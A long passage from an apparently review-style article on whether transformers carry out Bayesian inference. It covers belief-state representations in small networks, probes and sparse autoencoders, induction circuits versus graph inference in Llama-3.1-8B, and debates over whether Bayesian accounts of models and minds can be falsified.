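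Piotrowski and colleagues found this in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal close to the one their equation gives. The feed-forward part of the layer then bent it into the pattern of exact beliefs. The attention weights also fitted the theory. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the weight on a token $n$ places back should be proportional to $(1-3x)^n$. With $x=0.15$, each step back should multiply the weight by 0.55. The researchers noticed this decay before deriving it, but the derivation also gave the directions and relative lengths of the vectors that attention adds, and these matched too.

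When $x$ exceeds one third, the factor $1-3x$ is negative, so a token's influence should change sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, and networks with one attention head learned only an incomplete version of the beliefs and made worse forecasts. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the predicted pattern returned. A resource-rational analysis that included the limits of attention could predict this difference, but an analysis of the ideal predictor alone would have missed it. The equation fits best when the tokens are only moderately informative. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for the final correction by the feed-forward part.

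### From hidden states to topics

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of sources with probes, which are simple models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. They applied the probes to a sequence's embedding, meaning the activations at its last token.

One source produced numbers from a bell curve with unknown mean and spread. After ten numbers, the embedding accurately revealed their mean and spread, but the tenth was the only individual number it revealed accurately. The network had apparently summarised the data instead of memorising them. In another test, each sequence consisted of points from one of 784 possible rectangles. With 50 points and evenly spaced edges, a probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time.

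For a hidden Markov model with four states, a linear probe was 91% accurate on the probabilities of the next state and 81% accurate on the current state in the most probable path through the whole sequence. The theory predicts that the second quantity should be harder to read, because a predictor does not need it. But the two quantities are closely related, so a modest difference is weak support for the theory.

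Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) expanded the paper to cover large language models. Word order matters for grammar but much less for what a document is about, so one can roughly treat the words as independent draws from a mixture of topics. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical method, estimates such mixtures, and the researchers could read its estimates from language models' embeddings for both artificial and natural documents. For natural documents, however, nobody knows the true mixture, so the result shows that two models agree, not that either matches an exact posterior.

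### Keeping beliefs separate

A complete belief state for ordinary language would be too large to represent. If text depended on just 20 hidden variables with three possible values each, a joint belief would need a probability for every combination, or about 3.5 billion numbers. Tracking each variable separately would take only 40 numbers.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several sources or a separate belief about each. They ran five small sources in parallel and gave every combination of their outputs its own token, 432 in all. The network received no sign that the tokens had parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and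 the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular planes. Networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, also kept the beliefs separate.

Keeping a separate belief about each source loses no information in this case, because the evidence a token gives about one source doesn't depend on the others. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. A token that fits one source badly is now more likely to be noise, so an ideal predictor would give it less weight as evidence about the other four. Separate beliefs cannot represent this dependence. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and those trained on the noisiest data used more dimensions only later. With 20% noise, the activations stayed close to the form expected from separate beliefs throughout training. If larger models share this tendency, they should be slow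 to learn how hidden variables interact, and a Bayesian model that treats the variables as independent may predict their behaviour early in training better than the ideal predictor does.

### Looking for belief states in language models

Extending these tests to English is difficult because nobody can calculate the correct belief. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to English text. Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The active direction followed a Markov chain arranged in a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions because the program could compute how likely Gemma was to write each token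 under each direction.

A new transformer with 110 million weights learned from this text alone. A linear probe on its activations matched the posterior with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time. The ideal observer, given Gemma's probabilities, was right 76% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. But for a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among all eight, the $R^2$ on the same documents was still 0.41. Most of the probe's match therefore comes from the network recognizing the current direction from recent words. Only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the network learned how the variable moves. As a check, Jerpelea looked only at text before the first switch, where information about the ring cannot help, and the difference disappeared.

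In an existing model, researchers don't know which hidden variables to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the larger Gemma 2 9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. Such a shape could arise without any belief if different features respond to different kinds of text, so Levinson tested whether a position inside the shape predicts the next token better than the group's best single feature. Five of the 13 passed on at least one of two sets of samples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

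The evidence from steering was weaker. Pushing the activations towards a corner often changed the text as expected, but this also happened with the random groups, whose scores overlapped those of most real candidates. The best candidate, which seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, had the highest steering score and an advantage in prediction. However, that advantage appeared only near the corners of the triangle, not in the interior, where the model would be uncertain and a belief state should be most useful.

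### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may never use it. For example, one of the flight-recommendation models that Tsvilodub and colleagues studied did not fully use the information in its activations. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether their transformers used the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates, and Jerpelea's experiment did not include interventions either.

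The best way to answer this objection is to change the represented belief and see whether the forecasts change accordingly. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did this with Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its forecasts closely matched the bell curve, and the activations for bell curves with different means lay along a curved path.

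The researchers then tried to change the model's belief about the mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 produced the right average forecast but made the spread much too wide. Moving them along the curved path kept the spread close to its original value. The activations therefore control the forecast, and the shape of the path matters. But the researchers changed activations in the last layer, which feeds almost directly into the output, so an effect on the forecast is expected and reveals little about how the model arrives at its belief.

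Bigelow and colleagues found that linear probes could predict a model's emotion ratings from its activations as it read a story, before it was asked about emotions. Steering the activations also shifted the ratings, so the model does use some of this information. However, there is no exact posterior for how sad a story is, so the experiment cannot show whether the ratings change by the right amount.

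A more decisive test would use the three-bit source, where two histories can give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. A researcher could replace the network's belief from one history with its belief from the other, then give the network the same further tokens. If the network carries its belief forward, its later forecasts should match those for the history that supplied the replacement.

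A transformer might fail this test and still make perfect forecasts, because it can rebuild its belief from the original tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues' one-layer networks have to do this, because the exact belief appears only after attention has finished, too late to be passed to later positions. Replacing that belief would change the forecast at that position but not the next one. These networks therefore represent the ideal predictor's belief at every position but never compute it by updating the previous belief. This resembles Li and colleagues' explanation of how large models handle records of coin tosses. Deeper networks can pass partly formed beliefs to later positions, so a fair test would also have to intervene in their earlier layers.

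## Does an explanation by circuits replace a Bayesian one?

Researchers have argued over this question using a single experiment, in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reads a long list of words and picks up the hidden map that produced it. Some think the model infers the map, while others attribute the result to a simple copying circuit. The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because for some kinds of data, Bayes' rule requires copying in the right proportions.

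### A map in the activations

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. A random walk moved from each word to one of its neighbours, and the model saw only the list of words visited. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. As the list grew, accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster.

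The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the 16 averages formed a grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices also emerged in this way. When the words were the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual weekly circle stayed in the two main directions and the new ring appeared in the next two.

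To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words' average activations $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$E=\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2.$$

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers concluded that the model first learns the map and then uses it to predict. In a preliminary test, they moved the current word's activations to another word's position along the two main directions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change.

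The paper rejects copying as a simpler explanation because accuracy did not rise as it would in a model that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. This rules out perfect copying, but not a circuit that needs more repetitions to assign the copied word a high probability.

### The case for copying

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model doesn't need a map. In an induction circuit, previous-token heads record at each position which word came just before it. Induction heads then attend to positions where the preceding word matches the current one, and raise the probability of the words found there. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so every copied word is a valid next step.

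To test this, Arditi set the outputs of selected attention heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Random guessing among the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.20.

| Heads disabled | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

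Accuracy still rose as the context grew after the top induction heads were removed, and the grid remained visible in the activations. When the top previous-token heads were removed instead, accuracy stopped improving and the activations no longer formed the grid.

Arditi therefore suggests that the grid is a by-product of previous-token heads. These heads mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, a word's activations contain a little of each neighbour. In a toy model, Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

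$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j.$$

This alone produced a clear grid. If the starting vectors are perpendicular and equally long, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid end up with a cosine similarity of 0.4, two diagonally adjacent words with 0.1, and words more than two steps apart with 0.

According to the conference abstract, induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance. The ablations show that the model depends heavily on these heads, but not that the heads are sufficient. Showing that would require keeping the circuit and disabling the rest of the model. The toy model also leaves out the transformations that real attention heads apply. It doesn't explain why the grid appears so late either, since previous-token heads work from the start and an average over the last 200 words covers about as many neighbours after 300 words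 as after 1,400. Arditi acknowledges both gaps and limits the argument to this task. Copying pairs of words may not be enough when the text has several levels of structure, as in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025).

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) repeated the experiment and removed the three directions that contained most of the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Disabling 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the map as well lowered it to 20%, the same as random guessing. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads help the model predict.

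That conclusion fits the data, but so does a simpler one, that removing the map's directions may damage a pure copying circuit. If neighbour mixing creates the map, those directions also record which word came before, and induction heads depend on that information. Ransome found that when the same words changed places on the grid, the map lay in almost unrelated directions, as neighbour mixing would predict. Models seem to make little other use of the map. Arditi cites *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), in which models encoded the graph but had trouble using it for further spatial reasoning.

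### Grid against ring

In May 2026, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, in *Belief or Circuitry*, made two maps compete. They gave Llama-3.1-8B text that mixed stretches of a walk on a 4 × 4 grid with stretches of a walk on a 16-word ring. They fitted the formula that Bigelow and colleagues had used for accumulating evidence, but made the prior depend on how complicated each graph is. Naming one of 16 words takes 4 bits, and they charged 4 bits per link, so the grid's 24 links cost 96 bits and the ring's 16 links cost 64. The prior log odds for a graph of complexity $C$ are then

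$$b=b_0-\lambda C.$$

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a copying circuit would treat both graphs alike, which would make $\lambda$ about zero. The fitted $\lambda$ was positive, so the model needed more evidence to adopt the grid than to adopt the other graph.

With only two graphs, however, a positive $\lambda$ means only that the grid had the lower fitted prior, and something other than complexity could cause that. For example, a walk on the ring has 32 possible steps and a walk on the grid has 48, so the ring's steps recur more often. That would help any copying circuit whose predictions get stronger with repetition. The paper also reports that $b_0$ hit the limit of its search range in one of the two vocabulary conditions.

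The grid's crossover point came later when more of the text came from the ring. The paper presents this delay as competition between beliefs, and as something copying cannot explain. But any learner would need a longer text if less of it came from the grid.

The evidence from the activations has a more serious problem. The paper uses a normalised Dirichlet energy, which should fall as neighbouring words move closer together, but the reported value rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076. Sixteen unrelated random vectors arranged in a ring would score about 1.07, and a perfect circle would score 0.08. The rise is too small to show that the structure weakened, but it does not support the claim that the map and the accuracy developed together. The plots do show a clearer ring in the longer context. The two results could both be right, because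 a plot shows only two directions and the energy covers every direction.

When half the text followed a grid and half followed a ring, the activations contained both maps, in perpendicular sets of directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But such plots use principal components, which are always perpendicular, and the researchers have not yet measured how closely each set of directions matches its graph.

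They then used activation patching to test whether this information affects predictions. They took pairs of prompts that ended on the same word, one from each graph, and copied the final position's activations from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch to the grid's predictions, the effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. A high score near the end of a 32-layer model is almost guaranteed, because by then the activations contain most of the final prediction.

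Patching also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. The paper presents this as evidence against simple copying. But the patched activations came from a run on 1,400 tokens of the grid walk, which would contain each possible step about 29 times on average. An induction circuit could have copied those neighbours during that run.

The steering experiment had better controls. Steering new ring prompts towards the grid at the highest strength moved predictions 0.449 of the way there, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector computed from shuffled labels. The effect of steering towards the grid was also nearly proportional to its strength, as expected if steering adds a constant to the log odds. So the model contains a direction that separates the two graphs and influences its predictions.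 But that direction could represent particular next words instead of a type of graph, unless the words change places between prompts.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction circuits and inference about the graph operate side by side. That may be true, but they did not disable the induction heads to see whether any preference for the right graph survived. Their experiments show that the model has usable information about which graph it is on, but not whether that information comes from anything more than counting steps.

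### When counting is Bayesian inference

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler case in which the same network can be both Bayesian and an induction circuit. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, with a new table of transition probabilities for every sequence. They drew each row of the table independently from a uniform Dirichlet prior, so the ideal forecast is again a smoothed count, with one imaginary observation added for each token.

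Suppose the tokens are A, B, C and D, and that C has followed B three times and D has followed B once. After the next B, the ideal forecast gives C a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.5, D 0.25, and A and B 0.125 each.

A statistical induction head can do most of this calculation. The first layer records the preceding token at each position. When the current token is B, the second layer attends equally to every position that follows an earlier B and averages the tokens there, which gives the observed frequencies, 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. The remaining step is to halve each frequency and add 0.125, which gives the ideal forecast after four observations.

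Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can compute the raw frequencies, and reported that a simple adjustment to the output brings its loss close to the Bayesian optimum. The trained networks' attention patterns matched this design. The smoothing does not have to come from an explicit prior, since D'Angelo and colleagues found that a start marker can supply the imaginary observations.

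For this source, "it uses an induction head" and "it forecasts like an ideal Bayesian" answer different questions. As with the coin, the posterior depends on the data only through the counts, and the circuit collects those counts.

The dispute about Llama-3.1-8B is therefore partly about which prior describes it. A copying circuit resembles a Bayesian observer who treats each word's successors as unrelated to every other word's. When the walk reaches a word for the first time, this observer has no evidence about what follows it and gives each of the 16 words a probability of 1/16. An observer who knows that the words lie on a ring gives a probability of 0.5 to an immediate return, because the previous word must be one of the new word's two neighbours. After 1,400 tokens, both observers have seen nearly every step many times and make similar forecasts. First visits would therefore be a better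 test of whether the model knows the graph than the end of a long prompt.

### One forecast, more than one circuit

Researchers can also use Bayesian models to decide which circuits to look for. Gibson and colleagues used four Bayesian predictors to classify their Markov-chain networks at each stage of training. They then replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the forecast changed. They found a different circuit for each predictor.

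| The Bayesian predictor | The circuit that approximates it |
|---|---|
| Forecasts from how often each state has appeared | The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence |
| Uses those frequencies to identify a training chain | The same average, combined with the current state, retrieves a stored transition table |
| Forecasts from how often each state has followed the current one | An induction circuit |
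| Uses pairs of neighbouring states to identify a training chain | The network encodes the pairs, pools them into a summary of the chain, and uses the summary to retrieve a stored table |

The match is not always one to one. Gibson and colleagues showed in a simplified model that, with a suitable architecture, the circuit that summarises a chain can also make the ideal forecast for new chains. An induction circuit and a summarising circuit could then make the same forecasts on ordinary inputs, so comparing those forecasts could not distinguish them.

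### Testing whether a network carries out a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a standard for linking a network to an algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to something inside the network, and changing that part of the network must have the same effect as changing the variable. If $L$ is the network, $H$ the algorithm and $i$ a change to the network, the requirement is

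$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\omega$ translates the change to the network into a change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then applying $\tau$ must give the same result as making the change given by $\omega$ to the algorithm.

In the example with four tokens, the algorithm might have a variable for the counts after B. A researcher could run the model on a prompt in which C followed B once and D followed it three times, copy the activations thought to hold those counts, and insert them while the model processes the original prompt. If they do hold the counts, the forecast for C should fall from 0.5 to (1 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.25, and forecasts after other tokens should stay the same. The patching in *Belief or Circuitry* was less specific because it replaced all the activations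 at the final position, so any belief about the graph moved together with the rest of the forecast.

This standard is too easy to meet if $\tau$ can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues which implies that, under mild conditions, a large enough network that gives the right answers implements every algorithm for the task. A researcher with enough freedom in choosing $\tau$ could therefore find Bayes' rule in a network that only copies, or the reverse.

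Geiger and colleagues accept that such a match counts as implementation, but they do not think every match is explanatory. A useful match should also predict what the network does with new inputs, which usually requires a simple translation between the network's activations and the model's variables. In one network that compared pairs of objects, researchers found the expected variables just by rotating the coordinates of a layer. For the graph walks, a useful match would have to hold for new words, new positions and steps missing from the prompt.

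### How separate are the levels?

In Marr's scheme, the Bayesian account belongs at the computational level, but the induction head's place is less clear. Ku and colleagues put it at the implementation level. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because researchers have to justify where they draw each line. In a blog post of the same title, Angelou puts circuits at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for hardware such as processors and memory chips.

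The induction head shows why both choices are defensible. "Find earlier occurrences of this token and copy what followed" is an algorithm, because a short program could carry it out. The particular heads that Arditi disabled implement that algorithm in one model.

The philosophical disagreement is older than language models. Pillow (2024) objects that Marr's framework unduly favours the computational level, and Love (2015) argues for research that connects all three levels, even if that makes the distinctions between them seem unnecessary. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend a distinct role for each level, but hold that details of the mechanism constrain theories of the function. In the graph walks, for example, the discovery that Llama-3.1-8B depends on copying makes a prior with independent rows more plausible than a prior over whole graphs. Mathematical analysis of the ideal predictor could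 not have settled that, because each prior has its own ideal predictor.

### Which account answers which question?

The Bayesian account is better than the circuit account at predicting how forecasts change with the training data. Suppose a researcher trains a new network on chains whose rows usually favour a few tokens, so that the ideal forecast adds 0.1 imaginary observations per token instead of 1. After the same four observations, the ideal forecast for C is 3.1/4.4, or about 0.70, instead of 0.5. The researcher can calculate this before training begins, but couldn't get either number just from knowing that both networks will probably form induction heads.

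Circuits explain the effects of disabling parts of a language model better than the Bayesian formula does. Nothing in the formula corresponds to a previous-token head, so it cannot predict that disabling two such heads will hurt Llama-3.1-8B far more than disabling 32 random ones. However, a circuit found in a small model does not establish how a larger one works. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in models with more layers, although the principle of retrieving tokens from earlier matches remains.

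Explaining the course of training requires both accounts. Edelman and colleagues' networks predicted tokens from their overall frequencies for a long time before suddenly learning to count transitions. The loss during that plateau matches that of a Bayesian predictor limited to token frequencies. The circuit helps explain why the plateau lasts so long, because the first layer gets a useful training signal only once the second has partly formed. When the researchers changed the training data so that overall frequencies carried no information, the networks learned much faster, even as measured on the original kind of data.

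Combining the two accounts also gives a prediction about ablation. If disabling the previous-token heads removed all information about which word follows which, the model could do no better than predict from overall word frequencies, which would give an accuracy of 0.21 on the 4 × 4 grid. Arditi measured about 0.30 with the top 32 heads disabled, so some information about word order probably still reaches the model's predictions, perhaps through the weaker previous-token heads.

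## Can a Bayesian account of a model be proved wrong?

In the graph walks, the evidence for a prior favouring the simpler map came from fitting that prior to the model's behaviour. Psychologists have argued for years about whether a theory built this way can be proved wrong.

### The charge and the reply

In 2011, Jones and Love argued that much Bayesian psychology was unconstrained by data. If a theorist is free to choose the prior, the likelihood and the goal, any behaviour can be made to look rational. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on their article, sketches a proof of this claim.

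A year later, Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, collected cases in which theorists could adjust the prior or the goal to fit the data. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, and one group explained this with a prior that favours slow movement, while admitting that they had no direct evidence for it. Other experiments then found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast. Defenders of the theory answered that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit that result too. The goalkeeper example involves adjusting the goal. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, yet most of them jump early. One study called this optimal because goalkeepers feel worse about conceding if they stood still. If they had waited, that could also have been called optimal, with stopping the ball as the goal.

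Bowers and Davis also complained that Bayesian modellers seldom test their models against simpler alternatives. People's guesses about lifespans resemble a Bayesian observer's, but people might just answer "about 75" and add a few years for anyone already older. The same doubt applies to GPT-4. The bell-shaped prior that fits its answers predicts about 78 for a 30-year-old and 93 for a 90-year-old. A crude rule gives the same two numbers by taking the larger of 78 and the man's current age plus three. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by asking about a 75-year-old, for whom the Bayesian observer predicts about 83 and the rule gives 78.

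Bayesian psychologists replied to both articles. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, wrote that the unconstrained approach Jones and Love attacked did not exist. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, distinguished models from frameworks. A single experiment can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian framework, just as none could refute the germ theory of disease. A framework succeeds if it keeps producing models whose new predictions hold, and fails if its models need constant patching.

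Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian models have more free choices than other models. A researcher who builds a neural network model of the mind chooses its architecture, learning algorithm, starting point and training set. The choices in a Bayesian model are only easier to see, because the theorist has to write down the prior. Some theorists also base the prior on real-world data. For example, the best-known study of how people guess lifespans used records of how long people actually live.

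Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answered that they had never said Bayesian models had more free choices than other models. They had stressed the flexibility because Bayesians so often claimed to have less. They agreed that a framework should be judged by what it produces, but thought that a different prior would often fit the same data equally well. They also thought that Bayesians who did test rivals often picked straw men. The Bayesians' reply did not fully answer one point in Bowers and Davis's original article. A theory of the ideal solution makes no predictions about response times or the effects of brain damage, so it has fewer chances to fail, and its defenders can blame a failed prediction on the algorithm that approximates the ideal.

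### How much can a prior absorb?

A coin shows both the problem and its limit. A beta prior, written Beta($a$, $b$), acts like $a$ imaginary heads and $b$ imaginary tails, so the forecast of heads is

$$\frac{\text{heads}+a}{\text{tosses}+a+b}.$$

After three heads and one tail, a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a probability of 4/6, or 0.667, that the next toss is heads. If a network outputs 0.9 instead, a theorist can explain this with a Beta(15, 1) prior, which gives 18/20 = 0.9. Some prior will match any single forecast in the same way.

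But a Beta(15, 1) prior also requires the forecast for heads to be 18/21, or about 0.857, after another tail. If the network outputs 0.7 instead, that prior is wrong. Whether the theorist can find another prior that fits depends on which priors are allowed.

| Priors the theorist may use | Forecast after 3 heads and 1 tail | Forecast after another tail, if the previous one was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
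| Uniform | 0.667 | Already refuted |
| Beta(15, 1) | 0.9 | 0.857 |
| Any beta prior | Anything between 0 and 1 | Between 0.818 and 0.9 |
| Any prior over the coin's bias | Anything between 0 and 1 | Anything above 0, up to 0.9 |
| Any prior over any kind of source | Anything | Anything |

A prior over just two biases can produce a forecast of 0.9 followed by 0.7, which no beta prior can. If the first four tosses left an observer 71% sure of a coin with bias 0.99 and 29% sure of one with bias 0.68, the forecast of heads would be 0.9, and another tail would lower it to 0.7. But no prior over biases can make the forecast of heads rise after a tail or depend on the order of the tosses, so either result would refute every account that relies on such a prior.

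Nothing can refute the last row. Multiplying the probabilities a language model assigns to successive tokens gives a probability for every possible text. An observer who was certain that all text came from exactly that distribution would make the same predictions as the model and always follow Bayes' rule. So if any hypothesis is allowed, every language model is perfectly Bayesian, even a badly trained one.

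Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, proves a related result for an economist who observes a person's choices but not the information behind them. Unless the economist knows in advance which hypotheses the person considers, almost no choices can show that the person breaks Bayes' rule. The rule then requires only that the person never come to believe something that had a prior probability of zero. Researchers who study language models are in a better position because they write the prompt, so hidden information can't explain a strange forecast, but they still have to limit the hypotheses the model is assumed to consider.

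### Who sets the prior?

In an experiment with artificial data, the researcher sets the prior before training the network. Suppose a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases sees three heads and one tail, then gives heads a probability of 0.9. It has departed from the ideal predictor, and nobody can make the account fit by choosing a Beta(15, 1) prior afterwards. *Learning Source Structure* therefore describes its ideal predictor as a "quantitative, falsifiable reference". The network matched this reference in tests where it could easily have failed to, including a second version of the scrambled-label test, in which the reference's regret was 1.039 bits and the network's was 1.040.

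For a model trained on web text, researchers can estimate the prior from the text or infer it from the model's answers. An estimate from the text does not depend on the behaviour the prior has to explain. For example, 30 is more common in writing than 29, and Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

A prior inferred from a model's answers supports a Bayesian account only if it also predicts other answers. The prior recovered from GPT-4 for proteins that switch a gene on predicted other answers barely better than a uniform prior did. The persona account of fine-tuning is harder to prove wrong, because some set of prior probabilities for the characters would fit almost any rate of harmful answers.

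Some tests need no prior, such as the martingale test or checking that a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. But a failed martingale test refutes only the assumption that order doesn't matter, and even incoherent probabilities have a Bayesian explanation, the Bayesian Sampler, in which they result from inference from a few mental samples. Ku and colleagues point out that GPT-4's repeated answers to the same question vary most for middling probabilities. Sampling would produce this pattern, since the variance of a proportion in $N$ samples is $\theta(1-\theta)/N$, which is largest at $\theta=0.5$. But the rival theory also assumes sampling, so the pattern doesn't favour the Bayesian one.

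### "Under what assumptions is it Bayesian?"

Raventós and colleagues called their networks "non-Bayesian" because they behaved like ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* argues in response that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, not whether it is. Griffiths and colleagues had said much the same about people, since behaviour can only be optimal for a specified problem.

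The new question clears up a dispute that was partly about wording, since ridge regression is ideal for one prior and not for another. Theorists must also say which prior they mean. But the question always has an answer, as the last row of the coin table shows, so finding assumptions under which a network is Bayesian achieves nothing unless someone can check those assumptions separately.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, assuming that networks prefer simple solutions and learn ever more slowly from extra data. Their predictions come mostly from those two assumptions, so one could drop the word "Bayesian", call the formula a weighted average that depends on loss and complexity, and make the same predictions. According to *The Bayesian boom*, the psychologists Elqayam and Evans similarly argued that, for human reasoning, a plain description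 of what the mind computes does everything a standard of rationality can do. For the networks, though, the Bayesian derivation requires the weight to follow a logistic curve and specifies its inputs, whereas a theorist who was only describing the data could have chosen any curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues take the formula's successful predictions as support for the theory behind it. This is fair to the extent that the predictions could have failed. When the two predictors nearly agree, the formula allows the switch to memorising to come arbitrarily late, so it can fit both a network that memorises and one that is still generalising when training stops. It can therefore be tested only by predicting when the switch will happen, and the last two such predictions were wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute those errors to the training schedule, whose effect seemed to wear off, and they acknowledge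 a departure from the Bayesian ideal that their assumptions don't cover.

### What makes a test severe?

A test is severe if a false theory would probably fail it. By Bayes' rule, passing a severe test can be much stronger evidence for a theory than passing an easy one. If a false theory would pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If a false theory would pass only 5% of the time, a pass can multiply them by up to 20.

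The surest way to make a test severe is to fix the prediction before measuring anything. Bowers and Davis ask for priors and likelihoods "developed without regard to the data themselves". Li and colleagues wrote down their predictions about the weight of beliefs first, and most of the detailed ones failed. If they had fitted a formula afterwards instead, they might not have noticed that those predictions were wrong.

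A theory that needs fitted numbers should have few of them, and it should be tested on conditions well outside the range used for fitting. Most of the held-out steering strengths were not well outside that range. The choice of tasks also matters. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* objects that Bayesian psychologists choose which tasks to report and which version of the model to apply to each one.

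According to Griffiths and colleagues, a Bayesian model need not compete with accounts of mechanism, such as induction heads. It still has to be compared with alternatives such as a power law or a rule of thumb, which also predict behaviour without describing the mechanism. Each alternative should be given the same data and as many fitted parameters as the Bayesian model.

Finally, an intervention changes the one thing that matters according to the theory. For example, if researchers train a second network on a different family of coins, the theory predicts that the two networks will make different forecasts from the same tosses.

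| Kind of study | Prediction fixed first? | Fitted numbers | Held-out conditions | Non-Bayesian rival | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers and the ideal predictor | Yes | None | Sources outside the training family | Rare | Different training priors |
| Memorising and generalising | Shape and trend | Three per map | Other runs and times in the same map | A kernel theory, tested on other runs | Number of tasks, network width |
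| Errors predicted from the training objective | Direction only | None | Many tasks, several models | Discussed but not fitted | Probability of the answer |
| Learning curves and steering | No | Four or more | Later examples, or nearby steering strengths | Three other curves, without steering | Steering |
| Priors inferred from answers | No | A whole distribution | A few new questions | Repeating frequencies, for coins | Starting point of the chain |
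| Consistency of probabilities | Yes | None | Not applicable | Noisy sampling, which fits equally well | None |
| Fine-tuning as evidence about a character | Mostly direction | Priors never measured | New subjects | Accumulation, in one model | Removing persona directions |

The experiments with small transformers do best on every criterion except comparison with a rival, partly because any sensible learner gets closer to the ideal predictor as data accumulate. As Bowers and Davis point out, Bayesian and non-Bayesian solutions will therefore nearly always be highly correlated. A rival is most informative where its predictions differ from the Bayesian model's. For the Markov chains, a program could count each row of the table separately and smooth the counts by an amount fitted to the network. It would do well late in a sequence, but after a token's first appearance it would predict the next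 token no better than a uniform forecast, unlike the network trained on shared-base sources. A stronger rival would use overall token frequencies in those cases, with the smoothing again fitted to the network.

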